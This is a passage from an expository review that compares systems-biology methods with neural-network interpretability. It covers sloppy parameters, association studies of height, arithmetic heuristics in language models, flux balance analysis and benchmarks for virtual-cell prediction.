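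Whether the data reveal a change in the rates depends on the measurement error. At *t* = 5, moving the rates apart by 0.1 each changes *y* by 13% rather than 0.5%, but by then *y* has fallen below 1% of its starting value. An instrument with an error of 1% of the starting value would miss the change, while one with an error of 1% of the current value would detect it easily. Gutenkunst and colleagues divided the change in each molecule's level by that molecule's largest value, which amounts to assuming the first kind of instrument.

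They nevertheless argue that sloppiness is more than an artefact of modelling. Rate constants and binding strengths belong to the cell itself, because mutations and drugs change them rather than the eigenvectors of a Hessian. To test whether sloppiness came only from mixing fast reactions with slow ones, they also rescaled all the rates and concentrations in the growth-factor model to 1. The eigenvalues still spanned a factor of about 100,000.

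Researchers have, however, reduced sloppiness without changing the cell. *Thermodynamically consistent Bayesian analysis of closed biochemical reaction systems* (2010) does so by excluding combinations of rate constants that violate the laws of thermodynamics. That year, Joshua Apgar, Bruce Tidor and colleagues calculated that five well-chosen experiments could determine all 48 parameters of the growth-factor model to within 10%. Gutenkunst and colleagues had themselves accepted that experiments designed to isolate every parameter would remove the sloppiness.

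Such calculations assume that the model is correct. *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) warns that experiments chosen to estimate parameters precisely may also make the results depend on details the modeller left out. The model then no longer fits the data, and a precise estimate of one of its parameters may not describe anything in the cell. This is a serious problem for whole-cell models, which leave out a great deal.

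The dispute is easier to settle once somebody specifies the behaviour. An experiment that measures only how exactly *E. coli* adapts during chemotaxis will reveal little about the amount of CheR, but one that also measures the resting tumbling rate will reveal much more. One behaviour can be insensitive to certain parameter changes even though a fit to other data may well determine the same parameters. Alber and colleagues report that biologists are still debating this vigorously, and that it remains hard to guarantee that a model's parameters are identifiable.

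Whole-cell models are especially hard to check because each simulation is slow. *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge* (2015) describes a contest to estimate parameters in a modified version of the *M. genitalium* model, where each simulated cell took about a day on one processor core. At that speed, changing each of the 1,900 parameters just once would take more than five years on a single core. Since the simulation includes random events, one run per change would not be enough.

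### When the simulation is perfect

Interpretability researchers need no borrowed rate constants or fictitious forces, because running a neural network is already an exact simulation of it. But running the network explains it no better than the 6502 simulator explains the chip. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) argues that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than hidden information, since researchers know even the equations by which a network learns.

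Running the network gives the output for one input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, so nobody can find out what a language model will do in general by trying them all. An explanation should also cover untried inputs. One explanation might be that the model copies a name whenever the name appears only once, which a researcher could test by looking for counterexamples.

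The whole-cell model was useful partly because it could be wrong. It consists of thousands of claims about what particular molecules do, so when a simulated knockout died and the real one lived, Karr and colleagues knew that a claim was wrong or missing and could look for it. A copy of a neural network contains no claims about what its parts do and always behaves like the original, so we learn nothing when the two match.

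Even when the cell simulation was right, the researchers had to interpret its records. The computer had stored the timing of every simulated cell, but they had to notice that cells that began copying their DNA late finished the copying faster, suspect that the stock of DNA building blocks was the reason, and check that this stock predicted the copying time. They could then state the mechanism in a sentence or two without mentioning most of the 1,900 parameters.

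With an exact simulation that is easy to run, researchers can answer any causal question about one component and one prompt by experiment, so a short explanation is only a convenience for such questions. But they still have to choose the experiments, and the earlier work on backups and circuits suggests how easily a badly chosen one misleads. The simulation makes explanations much easier to test, but researchers still have to come up with them.

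### How many directions does a neural network use?

Alber and colleagues find it paradoxical that machine learning is popular among systems biologists, who worry about uncertain parameters in their own models but use AI models that may have a billion free parameters. Sloppiness may partly explain the paradox, since a model's predictions can be reliable even when most combinations of its parameters are uncertain.

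Some of a neural network's weights are strictly unidentifiable. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, leaves the output exactly the same, just as swapping *a* and *b* does. So it makes little sense to ask what a particular weight means apart from the others. Researchers have instead looked for a small number of combinations of weights that matter.

In 2024, Jialin Mao, Pratik Chaudhari and colleagues, including James Sethna from Gutenkunst's group, published the most direct application of these ideas. They trained image classifiers of many designs and sizes, using different starting weights and training methods. At many points during training, they recorded the probability each classifier gave to every category for every image. Each record is a point in a space with a huge number of dimensions, and training traces a path through it. Nearly all the paths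 lay close to the same surface, which had only a few dimensions. Larger classifiers moved along it faster than smaller ones, and even classifiers that started from very different predictions ended up following a similar route.

This surface is in the space of predictions, so we can infer little from it about the weights. Two classifiers can make the same predictions at every stage of training and compute them differently. The result shows that classifiers get better at the task in a similar order, perhaps because some images are easier than others, but it doesn't show that they share circuits. It also covers only image classification, and a language model's paths might need more dimensions.

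The stiff directions in a neural network's weights may contribute little to its learning. In 2018 Guy Gur-Ari, Daniel Roberts and Ethan Dyer found that the gradients of image classifiers soon come to lie mostly in a few stiff directions, about as many as there are categories. But when Minhak Song, Kwangjun Ahn and Chulhee Yun restricted training to those directions in 2024, the classifiers stopped improving. When they instead removed those directions from each update, training went about as well as before. A likely reason is that training bounces back and forth along the stiff directions and makes its slow progress along the others.

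The Hessian can also miscount the directions that matter, because it treats every direction with zero curvature as free. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory offers a better count. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings that raise the loss, the error that training minimises, by less than ε. For small ε, and apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

*V*(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

where λ now stands for the learning coefficient rather than an eigenvalue. If the loss rises with the square of the distance in some direction, the permitted distance is proportional to ε^(1/2), so this direction adds ½ to λ. A direction that never affects the loss adds nothing. Ordinary models with *d* parameters have λ = *d*/2, so 2λ is an effective number of parameters.

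The two decaying substances show the difference. Suppose we measure *y* at several times. If both rates change by the same amount, the squared error rises with the square of that change, which adds ½ to the total. Moving the rates apart by a distance *u* changes *y* in proportion to *u*², so the squared error rises with *u*⁴ and the permitted distance is proportional to ε^(1/4), which adds ¼. The total is ¾, or one and a half effective parameters, whereas counting with the Hessian gives only one. Learning theorists call such flatness "degeneracy", meaning that different weights give the same loss, not that different parts do the same job.

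In 2023, Edmund Lau and colleagues worked out how to estimate λ for a trained neural network by sampling weights near its own. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues then tracked λ over the training of a small transformer with about three million weights. Changes in λ divided training into stages that matched changes in what the transformer could do. It first learned which tokens often follow each other, then common longer phrases, and later how to continue a sequence that had already appeared in the text. Tracking λ could help researchers decide when during training to look for a new circuit. But λ is a single number, so they cannot use it to determine what the circuit does. The estimate also depends on sampling settings that researchers have to tune.

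Attempts to get from the count to the parts have had mixed results. In 2024 Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues used gradients to describe a neural network's activations along new directions, and left out the directions that do not affect later computation. On small networks, including one for modular addition, their method found more relevant features than a standard statistical method. On language models it brought no substantial improvement.

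A 2025 study of language models by Jack Merullo and colleagues at the company Goodfire shows what researchers might lose by ignoring sloppy directions. The team estimated the curvature of the loss, averaged over many texts, and removed the parts of the weights that lay in the flattest directions. The models largely stopped reciting passages memorised from the training data and mostly kept their logical reasoning, but they became worse at arithmetic and recalling facts.

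Merullo and colleagues attribute this to averaging. A memorised passage depends sharply on certain directions, but hardly any other text does, so those directions look flat when the curvature is averaged over many texts. Skills that many texts require rely on a shared set of directions, which therefore look stiff. If this is right, a researcher who wants to know how a language model recalls a particular fact should measure the curvature on texts about that fact, because the directions that do not matter on average may be the ones that store it.

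## Association studies and traits with thousands of small causes

Geneticists looking for the genes behind common traits learned that effects too small to notice individually can still matter if there are thousands of them. Quackenbush (2022), in *Looking back at the first twenty years of genomics*, recalls that when the draft human genome appeared, many people expected it to reveal the genetic roots of most diseases quickly. They also expected each disease to have only a few genetic causes. For example, Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017), in *An expanded view of complex traits*, cite a 1999 study of siblings with autism, which concluded that perhaps 15 or more places in the genome must contribute, a number that seemed strikingly high at the time.

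### One test for every variant

Human DNA differs between people at millions of single letters, where some people have, for example, an A and others a G. People have two copies of each chromosome other than the sex chromosomes, so a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant. In a genome-wide association study, researchers count the copies of hundreds of thousands of variants or more in many people. For each variant, they test whether people with more copies are, say, taller on average. A million tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce about 50,000 false positives, so they accept a variant only if its *p*-value is below 0.05/1,000,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁸.

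The results are usually combined in an additive model:

trait = average + Σ βᵢ*x*ᵢ + remainder,

where *x*ᵢ is the number of copies of variant *i* and βᵢ is the effect of each copy. The remainder includes the environment, any variants left out and any interactions. For example, suppose that three variants affect height:

| Variant | Effect per copy | Anna's copies | Anna's total | Ben's copies | Ben's total |
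|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 mm | 2 | +6 mm | 0 | 0 mm |
| 2 | −2 mm | 1 | −2 mm | 2 | −4 mm |
| 3 | +1 mm | 0 | 0 mm | 1 | +1 mm |
| Sum | | | +4 mm | | −3 mm |

The model predicts that Anna will be 7 mm taller than Ben. If she is actually 50 mm taller, the other 43 mm are part of the remainder. The statistician Ronald Fisher showed in 1918 that the sums of many such small contributions follow a bell curve, so discrete genes can produce a continuous trait like height.

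Fisher's theory did not specify how many genes affect a trait. The first association studies were disappointing. *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* describes three early studies of height, with more than 50,000 people in total, that found 54 places in the genome linked to height. Most had not been linked to height before, but together they explained only about 5% of the variation.

A typical variant that passed the threshold explains too little of the variation in height to be "the gene for" height. If a fraction *p* of all copies in the population carry a variant, and each of those copies changes the trait by β on average, the variant contributes 2*p*(1 − *p*)β² to the variance of the trait. Boyle and colleagues put the typical effect of a variant that passed the threshold at 1.43 mm, so if *p* is one half, the variant contributes about 1 mm². The standard deviation of height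 among adults of one sex is about 65 mm, so the total variance is about 4,200 mm², and the variant explains about 0.02% of it.

Most of the missing variation came from variants that had failed the significance test. Boyle and colleagues used one study to predict whether each variant makes people taller or shorter, then checked the predictions in a separate group of people. Even variants with *p*-values as high as 0.5 tended to affect height in the predicted direction. The median variant in the genome had an effect of 0.14 mm, although much of this comes from nearby variants that people inherit along with it. They estimated that more than 100,000 variants affect height independently.

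### Height in 5.4 million people

The largest study of height is *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022), which combined 281 studies with 5.4 million participants, about three quarters of them of mainly European ancestry. It tested about 1.4 million variants and found 12,111 independent associations. In people of European ancestry who had not taken part, these variants explained 40% of the variation in height. The average height of a person's parents explained 44%, and the two together explained 54%, partly because the variants can also predict differences between siblings, whose parental average is the same.

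The associations lie in 7,209 segments that cover about 21% of the genome. In people of European ancestry, these segments contain essentially all of the variation in height that common variants can explain. Segments around a random set of similar variants contained only 27% of it. Height therefore has thousands of causes, but they cluster near genes known to cause skeletal growth disorders when damaged. One such gene, *ACAN*, has 25 independent associations around it.

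Predictions were much worse for people of other ancestries. The 12,111 variants explained only about 10–20% of the variation in their height, and the least in people of African ancestry. A variant in an association study is often only a marker for a nearby variant that affects the trait, and the two may occur together less often in another population. Some variants are also common in one population and rare in another. Yengo and colleagues calculate that these two differences can explain up to about 84% of the loss of accuracy between people of European and African ancestry. This suggests that a prediction based on markers can fail in a new population even when most of the causes are the same.

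### Core genes and all the others

*GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* found that even simple traits, such as the level of urate in the blood, can have an enormous number of genetic causes. So even if height or diabetes depends on several processes, each with its own genes, that may not fully explain why so many genes affect it.

Boyle and colleagues proposed what they call the omnigenic model. A modest number of core genes affect a trait directly. All the other genes that are active in the relevant cells are peripheral, and affect the trait only by changing how the core genes work. Since a cell's genes regulate one another through a dense molecular network, almost any active gene is only a few steps from a core gene. Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019), in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*, later made the model formal. In a simplified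 version,

effect of a peripheral gene = Σ (its effect on a core gene) × (that core gene's effect on the trait),

where the sum runs over all core genes. Suppose that a peripheral gene raises the activity of two core genes by 4% each and lowers that of a third by 3%, and that each percent adds 0.1 mm to height. The total is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 mm. Such effects are small, but peripheral genes may outnumber core genes by 100 to 1. If each contributes only a twentieth as much to the variance as a core gene does, together they contribute five times as much as the core genes.

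The evidence from schizophrenia fits this picture. Variants near genes active mainly in the brain contribute more per variant, but variants near genes active in most tissues contribute more in total because there are more of them. Genes active mainly in other tissues contribute little or nothing, so "omnigenic" is an exaggeration. This evidence doesn't show that the effects travel through core genes, however. At the time, biologists had little data on how a small change in one gene affects distant ones.

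Wray and colleagues (2018), in *Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied by the Core Gene Omnigenic Model*, agree that common diseases have very many genetic causes but doubt that each disease has a small set of core genes. They think the evidence fits robust biological systems with several backups, and that researchers should not design experiments around a search for core genes. They would rather sort patients into groups that may need different treatments.

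The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Boyle and colleagues had already allowed that core and peripheral genes may differ only by degree, and that some diseases may have no core genes at all. They also suggested a testable definition of core genes, under which the peripheral genes should add no information about the trait once we know the state of all the core genes. The practical disagreement is about what to do next, since Boyle and colleagues recommended looking for rare variants with large effects to find more core genes.

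### From an association to a mechanism

The strongest evidence that association studies can reveal mechanism comes from combining them with knockouts or similar experiments. Ota, Spence and colleagues (2025) studied the average amount of haemoglobin in a person's red blood cells in *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits*. They used DNA from about 450,000 people to estimate how much a broken copy of each gene raises or lowers this amount. They then used data from an experiment in which other researchers had turned down nearly 10,000 genes in leukaemia cells, one gene per cell, and measured each cell's mRNA. They grouped genes that are active together into 60 "programs" and calculated how each gene affects each program.

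Most of the strongest genetic effects could be traced to three processes: making haemoglobin, cell division, and autophagy, in which a cell digests its own components. The diagram correctly predicted the direction of effect for 43 of 59 top genes, significantly better than guessing. It could also explain why *SUPT5H* has one of the largest effects on haemoglobin. The gene acts on all three processes, and its effects on them all change the amount of haemoglobin in the same direction. The method did not work for traits of other blood cells, such as the number of lymphocytes, probably because the leukaemia cells resemble immature red blood cells.

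Associations can also suggest drug targets, but different kinds of study produce different candidates. *Specificity, length and luck drive gene rankings in association studies* (Spence, Mostafavi and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary association studies with burden tests, which pool the rare mutations that break a given gene. Across 209 traits, only 26% of the genes from burden tests lay in the top regions from association studies. For height, the gene *NPR2* ranked second in the burden test, but its region ranked 243rd in the association study. The region around *HHIP* ranked third in the association study but had essentially no signal in the burden test.

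Spence and colleagues explain this by how specific a gene is to the trait, which they define as

Ψ = γ₁²/Σ γₜ²,

where γ₁ is the effect of breaking the gene on the trait of interest, and the sum runs over all traits that matter for survival and reproduction. A gene that changes height by 2 units and nothing else has Ψ = 4/4 = 1. A gene that changes height and two other traits by 3 units each has Ψ = 9/27 = 1/3, although it matters more for height. Natural selection keeps mutations that break such a gene rare, so a burden test tends to miss it. An association study can still find it through a variant that changes its activity only in, say, growing bone. Spence and colleagues suggest that specific genes may be better drug targets because blocking them has fewer side effects. This might be why evidence from burden tests predicts success in drug trials better than evidence from ordinary association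 studies.

An association study alone doesn't show how a variant acts. Most associated variants lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins, and up to 31% of those associated with height are more than 50,000 DNA letters from any gene. Even after studying 5.4 million people, Yengo and colleagues call identifying the responsible genes and mechanisms a key bottleneck.

The small effect of a common variant is a poor guide to the effect of a drug or a knockout, so it isn't a good reason to reject a drug target. Common variants near *HMGCR*, the gene for the enzyme that statins block, change LDL cholesterol by only a few percent, while statins often lower it by a third or more. Suppose that a pathway's output is *x*/(*x* + 0.1), where *x* is the amount of an enzyme relative to normal. A variant that lowers *x* by 5% reduces the output by about 0.5%. Removing the enzyme completely would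 reduce the output to zero, but extrapolating in a straight line from the variant would predict a fall of only about 10%.

### Arithmetic with thousands of neurons

Interpretability researchers need association studies less, because they can ablate any component directly. The additive model suits transformers quite well, because the contributions of heads and neurons to a token's score add up, apart from the final normalisation. Researchers can therefore ask whether a few components contribute most of the right answer's score or thousands each contribute a little.

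In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) measured how many components four language models, mainly Llama 3 with eight billion weights, need to answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They tested each set of components, or circuit, by replacing the activity of all other components with its average over arithmetic prompts. When they kept all the blocks of neurons, six of Llama 3's 1,024 attention heads were enough for a faithfulness of at least 0.96 in addition, subtraction and division. Multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 0.90. They then removed neurons from the last 16 layers and found that keeping about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, was enough for high faithfulness.

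So each arithmetic operation in this model depends on about 3,200 neurons, a small fraction of the total but far too many to call any one of them the "subtraction neuron". Most respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers, a particular last digit, or a particular remainder after division by some number. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

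To see how such rules can combine, suppose three neurons each add one point to certain answers to 226 − 68. One adds its point to numbers from 150 to 180, another to numbers that end in 8, and a third to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two give 158, 168 and 178 two points each, and the third gives 158 a third point, so the correct answer wins even though none of the neurons computes it.

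Ablations support this account. When the researchers ablated all the neurons of one type, accuracy on prompts to which the rule applies fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and it fell less on other prompts. The model still got many of the answers right because other rules also contributed to them. The model's mistakes also fit the account, since prompts it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than those it got right, but these neurons added slightly less to the right answer in total. Nikankin and colleagues also cite a study of a transformer that was trained on the board game Othello and picks out legal moves with many heuristics of this kind.

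However, their measure of faithfulness is based on the right answer's score divided by the highest score of any answer, so a circuit can score 0.96 while some of its answers are wrong. Counting right answers instead can make one neuron look decisive when it contributes no more than the others. Suppose that ten neurons each add 0.5 to the right answer's score and a wrong answer scores 3.2. The model is wrong with six neurons and right with seven, even though the seventh adds the same amount as the rest. Researchers should therefore report both the score and the accuracy as they restore components.

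### Many causes, or the wrong units?

A behaviour can also look scattered because researchers have divided the neural network into the wrong parts. Suppose a single feature is spread equally over 100 neurons, and later layers read it by adding up those neurons' activity. Ablating one neuron weakens the feature by 1%, so the behaviour seems to have 100 tiny causes. Ablating the feature itself removes the behaviour. Counting neurons therefore can't establish whether a behaviour is really spread out, even if, as Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott have argued, many weak connections make neural networks hard to explain.

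Researchers can first check whether the neurons are active together. If 100 neurons represent one feature, their activity should rise and fall in proportion across prompts. The arithmetic neurons don't do this, which rules out the simplest version of the objection but not a subtler one. A model might represent the last digit of a number as an angle on a circle, like the transformer that does clock arithmetic. A neuron that responds to one part of the circle would look like a rule for numbers ending in 8, and a neuron that responds to the next part would look like a rule for numbers ending in 9. The ten apparent rules would all depend on the same two-dimensional representation.

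In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found evidence for such representations when they studied addition in three language models, two of which Nikankin's group had also studied. They found that the models represent numbers on a helix, which combines several such circles with a straight line, and add by combining the angles. Nikankin and colleagues had called an earlier, similar finding only a partial view, because many other features and heuristics also contribute. The two accounts are compatible if the heuristic neurons take the angles as input. The attribution graphs of Lindsey's group, which leave part of the computation unexplained, also suggest something between the two. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features estimate the rough size of the sum while others compute its last digit.

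A description with fewer parts is not automatically better. Adding up the effects of all 12,111 variants gives a single number that predicts height, but no cell computes that number, and it is no closer to a mechanism than the list of variants. Similarly, a researcher can train a probe to find a direction that represents "the right answer" in a language model's last layers, but that direction combines all the scattered contributions into one feature without explaining where they came from. A description may also have fewer parts because it misses some causes. Burden tests, for example, make a trait look simpler partly because they overlook genes with many functions.

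A better decomposition should therefore reach the same faithfulness with fewer parts, on prompts not used to find those parts. It should also let researchers predict the effects of new interventions. For arithmetic, they could remove the circle for last digits and check whether all the last-digit rules fail together while the range rules survive. They could also rotate the angle by a tenth of a turn, which should change the last digit of the answer by one. If removing random planes of the same size does as much damage, or if most of the last-digit rules survive without the circle, the many small causes are probably real.

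## Predicting and changing behaviour without tracing the mechanism

Geneticists can partly predict height from DNA without knowing how most of the variants act, and for some purposes that is enough. Several useful methods in biology predict or change a phenotype without tracing the causes inside the cell, and interpretability researchers have similar methods for neural networks. Since these methods give us no mechanism to check, we have to judge them by their results, and good results mean little unless we compare them with those of a much simpler method.

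### Growth from a balance sheet

To predict how a cell's metabolism changes over time, a biologist needs to know how fast each enzyme works. Helmy and Selvarajoo (2026), in *Systems biology in the era of AI*, blame the large number of such parameters for slow progress with these models. Flux balance analysis avoids the problem by calculating only fluxes, the rates at which material passes through each reaction. As *Acetate and glycerol are not uniquely suited for the evolution of cross-feeding* explains, it assumes that the metabolism is in a steady state and that the cell optimises something, usually its growth. The calculation is

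maximise *Z* = **c** · **v**, subject to **Sv** = 0 and *l*ᵢ ≤ *v*ᵢ ≤ *u*ᵢ.

The vector **v** lists the fluxes, and **c** gives the contribution of each to growth. The matrix **S** has a row for each substance and a column for each reaction. Each entry is the number of molecules of the substance that the reaction makes, or a negative number if the reaction uses them up. The condition **Sv** = 0 therefore means that the amount of each substance stays constant. The last condition sets a lower and an upper limit on each flux.

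Suppose that a bacterium imports sugar at a rate *v*₁ of at most 10. It can respire the sugar at a rate *v*₂, which yields 10 units of energy per molecule, but it has only enough oxygen for a rate of 4. It can also ferment the sugar at a rate *v*₃, which yields 2 units. The sugar stays in balance if

*v*₁ − *v*₂ − *v*₃ = 0,

and if growth depends only on energy, then *Z* = 10*v*₂ + 2*v*₃. The best solution is to respire as much as the oxygen allows and ferment the other 6, which gives 40 + 12 = 52. (*E. coli* with plenty of sugar does something similar, and excretes the leftover acetate.) To simulate a knockout, we set a flux to zero and repeat the calculation:

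| Reaction removed | Import | Respiration | Fermentation | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 6 | 52 |
| Fermentation | 4 | 4 | 0 | 40 |
| Respiration | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Respiration and fermentation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Import | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cell must import the sugar to survive. It can lose either of its two ways of using the sugar, but losing both is fatal, so the method can also predict genetic interactions.

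Flux balance analysis uses no rate constants. In a real cell, the amounts and speeds of the enzymes determine the fluxes, and the method assumes that evolution has set those amounts and speeds well. Its inputs are the proportions in which each reaction consumes and produces substances, and some limits, such as the rate of sugar uptake. *Design Constraints on a Synthetic Metabolism* describes how biologists work out the reactions from biochemical experiments and by comparing the enzyme genes of sequenced organisms. The method cannot predict the concentration of a substance or how quickly a cell responds to a change.

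In 2000 Jeremy Edwards and Bernhard Palsson used flux balance analysis to predict whether mutants of *E. coli* would grow, and were right in 68 of 79 cases. In 2017 Jonathan Monk and colleagues reached 93.4% accuracy across 1,515 genes and 16 nutrients. But most single deletions don't stop growth, so calling every gene dispensable would also be right most of the time. David Bernstein and colleagues therefore recommended in 2023 that researchers score such predictions with a measure that focuses on the deletions that do stop growth. They also found that some of the errors came from the experiments. Mutants that could not make certain vitamins had grown in a medium that lacked them, probably because neighbouring cells had supplied the vitamins.

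The assumption of optimal growth is more doubtful. In 2002 Rafael Ibarra, Edwards and Palsson grew *E. coli* on glycerol, and at first it grew more slowly than the calculation predicted. After about 700 generations it had evolved to grow at the predicted rate. A new knockout strain has also had no time to evolve optimal growth. Daniel Segrè and colleagues suggested that its fluxes instead stay as close as possible to those of the original strain, and this matched measurements on one mutant better than assuming optimal growth did.

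The method is also weaker on pairs of genes. In 2011 Balázs Szappanos and colleagues measured genetic interactions among the metabolic genes of yeast and found that flux balance analysis missed most of them. The analysis is still a quick way to choose experiments. *A curated C. difficile strain 630 metabolic network*, for instance, applies it to a bacterium that infects the gut, to find reactions that the bacterium needs and a drug might block.

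### Finding drugs by what they do

In phenotypic screening, chemists test many compounds on cells or animals, rather than on a chosen protein, and keep those that produce the desired change, whatever protein they act on. Researchers at Schering-Plough found the cholesterol drug ezetimibe by following its effect in animals. It went on sale in 2002, two years before they identified its target, a protein that takes up cholesterol in the gut.

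In 2011 David Swinney and Jason Anthony compared phenotypic screening with target-based screening by tracing the origins of the new medicines that the US regulator approved between 1999 and 2008. Of the 50 small molecules that were the first to work by a particular mechanism, 28 came from phenotypic screening and 17 from target-based screening, although companies had concentrated on targets for years. Of the 164 drugs that shared a mechanism with an earlier drug, 83 came from target-based screening and 30 from phenotypic screening. This makes sense, because a chemist can aim at a target only after somebody has found out that it matters.

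Jörg Eder, Richard Sedrani and Christian Wiesmann repeated the count in 2014 with approvals up to 2013 and got nearly the opposite result. Of 113 first-in-class drugs, they attributed 78 to target-based work and eight to phenotypic screening. Some of the difference came from the later years, when more target-based projects had had time to finish, and some from including biological drugs such as antibodies, which accounted for 33 of the 78. The rest arose because Eder and colleagues counted a drug as phenotypic only if it came from testing a large number of compounds without a target in mind. They put another 25 drugs, whose discoverers had started from a compound with known effects, into a separate category.

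Arash Sadri widened the count in 2023 to all approved small-molecule drugs and credited target-based tests with only 9.4% of them. But his count includes many drugs that are older than the method, so it is weak evidence about which approach a company should choose today. None of the three counts can settle that question, because they include only successes and nobody has published the number of attempts. If companies ran five target-based projects for each phenotypic one, equal numbers of approved drugs would mean that phenotypic projects succeeded five times as often.

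The successes since then include daclatasvir, a drug for hepatitis C. Chemists found its parent compound by screening for compounds that stopped the virus's RNA from copying itself inside cells. The compound turned out to act on NS5A, a viral protein with no known enzyme activity, which few would have picked as a target. However, a compound that works in a phenotypic screen on cells in a dish may do nothing for a patient if the disease depends on something the dish lacks.

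### Virtual cells and the sum of two numbers

Researchers now hope to run such screens on a computer. A "virtual cell" in this sense is a neural network that predicts how a cell's gene activity will change after a perturbation, such as turning one gene down. Unlike the whole-cell simulations of *M. genitalium*, it contains no list of reactions. Researchers usually train it first on measurements of millions of undisturbed cells and then on a smaller number of perturbation experiments.

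Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven such models with deliberately crude alternatives. They used an experiment in which other researchers had turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and then had to predict the other half. The main rival was an additive baseline,

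prediction for A and B together = *y*(A) + *y*(B) − *y*(control),

where *y* is the activity of a gene on a logarithmic scale. If a gene's activity is 5.0 in control cells, 6.0 with A turned up and 5.5 with B turned up, the baseline predicts 6.5 for the pair. It uses no data on pairs at all. Every deep model had a substantially larger error.

Adding the separate effects of two genetic changes cannot predict how they interact, so this is where a trained model ought to be most useful. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions in the data and scored each model on whether its predictions departed from the sum where the measured effects did. None did better than a baseline that always predicts no change. This baseline does surprisingly well because in the most common interactions, the combined effect is smaller than the sum. If A and B each raise a gene's activity by 2 but together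 raise it by only 2.5, the sum is 4, and a prediction of zero is correctly below it. The deep models rarely predicted effects larger than the sum, and when they did, they were usually wrong.

The next test used single genes whose perturbation was not in the training data. No deep model consistently beat either the average of the training data or a linear model that describes each perturbation and each measured gene with ten numbers. For most genes, the predictions of several deep models did not change with the perturbation. The best results came from a linear model that took its description of the perturbations from experiments in a different cell line. Data on undisturbed cells, which make up nearly all of the deep models' training data, helped only a little.

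The comparison used four data sets, all from laboratory cell lines. But the researchers had asked the models' developers to check their code, and others found much the same. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, by Wong, Hill and Moccia at Pfizer (2025), also reports that a simple baseline beat the best deep models.

### Was the yardstick at fault?

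Some researchers replied that the baselines did well because of the metrics used. Perturbed cells tend to differ from control cells in similar ways, for example because many perturbations stress them. A prediction of the average response therefore correlates well with almost any real response. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné and colleagues found that such averages performed about as well as established methods on ten data sets. They proposed judging a prediction by how well it captures what distinguishes that perturbation from the others.

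In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues checked 13 measures of success on 14 data sets, using positive and negative controls. If a measure gives 0.80 to the average response (the negative control) and 0.82 to a repeat of the real experiment (the positive control), even a perfect model could beat the average by only 0.02, which noise might hide. A well-calibrated measure gives the two controls very different scores. Ordinary squared error often failed this check, while measures that used ranks or gave more weight to the genes that really change passed. On those measures, the deep models beat the average and linear baselines, and in some cases the additive one.

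This is a fair criticism of the earlier comparisons, but a test restricted to the genes that change most contains no negative examples, as Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) point out in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*. A model could wrongly predict changes in hundreds of other genes without being penalised. They also suggest predicting something closer to what biologists care about, such as how fast cells multiply or how strongly they contract. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the dispute as unresolved and recommends choosing the measure to suit the intended use.

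### Two public contests

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, has tried to settle the question with an annual contest, the Virtual Cell Challenge. In 2025, teams had to predict the effects of turning down genes in one line of human stem cells, after training on other perturbations of the same cells. More than 300 teams submitted final entries. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the models did not consistently beat naive baselines across all measures, and the winners had combined deep learning with ordinary statistics. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes a 15th-place entry based on a regression model from 1970.

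The scoring had loopholes. Almost every model did worse than the baseline on the average error per gene, but the rules did not penalise this, so the leading teams stopped trying to reduce it. Another measure rewarded predictions for being distinguishable from one another, so a team could raise its score by exaggerating every effect.

For 2026 the organisers used six measures and set a harder task. Teams had to predict responses in cell lines for which they saw only undisturbed cells (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). On the new scale, predicting the average response scores 0 and a repeat of the real experiment scores 1. The sequencing company Illumina (2026) won with a score of 0.44, helped by its Billion Cell Atlas, a large collection of perturbation experiments. The second and third teams scored 0.33. The median on the public leaderboard was 0.071, so a typical entry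 was hardly better than predicting the average response.

All the best teams started from real experiments. Published experiments had already turned down 298 of the 300 genes in two other cell lines, and the teams adjusted those results to the new cells. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that two independent researchers took second place with 222 public data sets and no pretrained model. The third-place team used a large pretrained model, but combined its output with existing experiments and then corrected it statistically.

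According to Arc's analysis of the results, as DeepTech深科技 reports it, the leading models had learned what cells have in common much better than what makes each cell line different. For the same gene, their predictions for different cell lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the real responses had a similarity of only 0.55. The models also predicted too many changes. A typical perturbation significantly changed 22 to 44 genes, but the winning model predicted about 500, which makes Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze's worry about missing negative examples a practical one.

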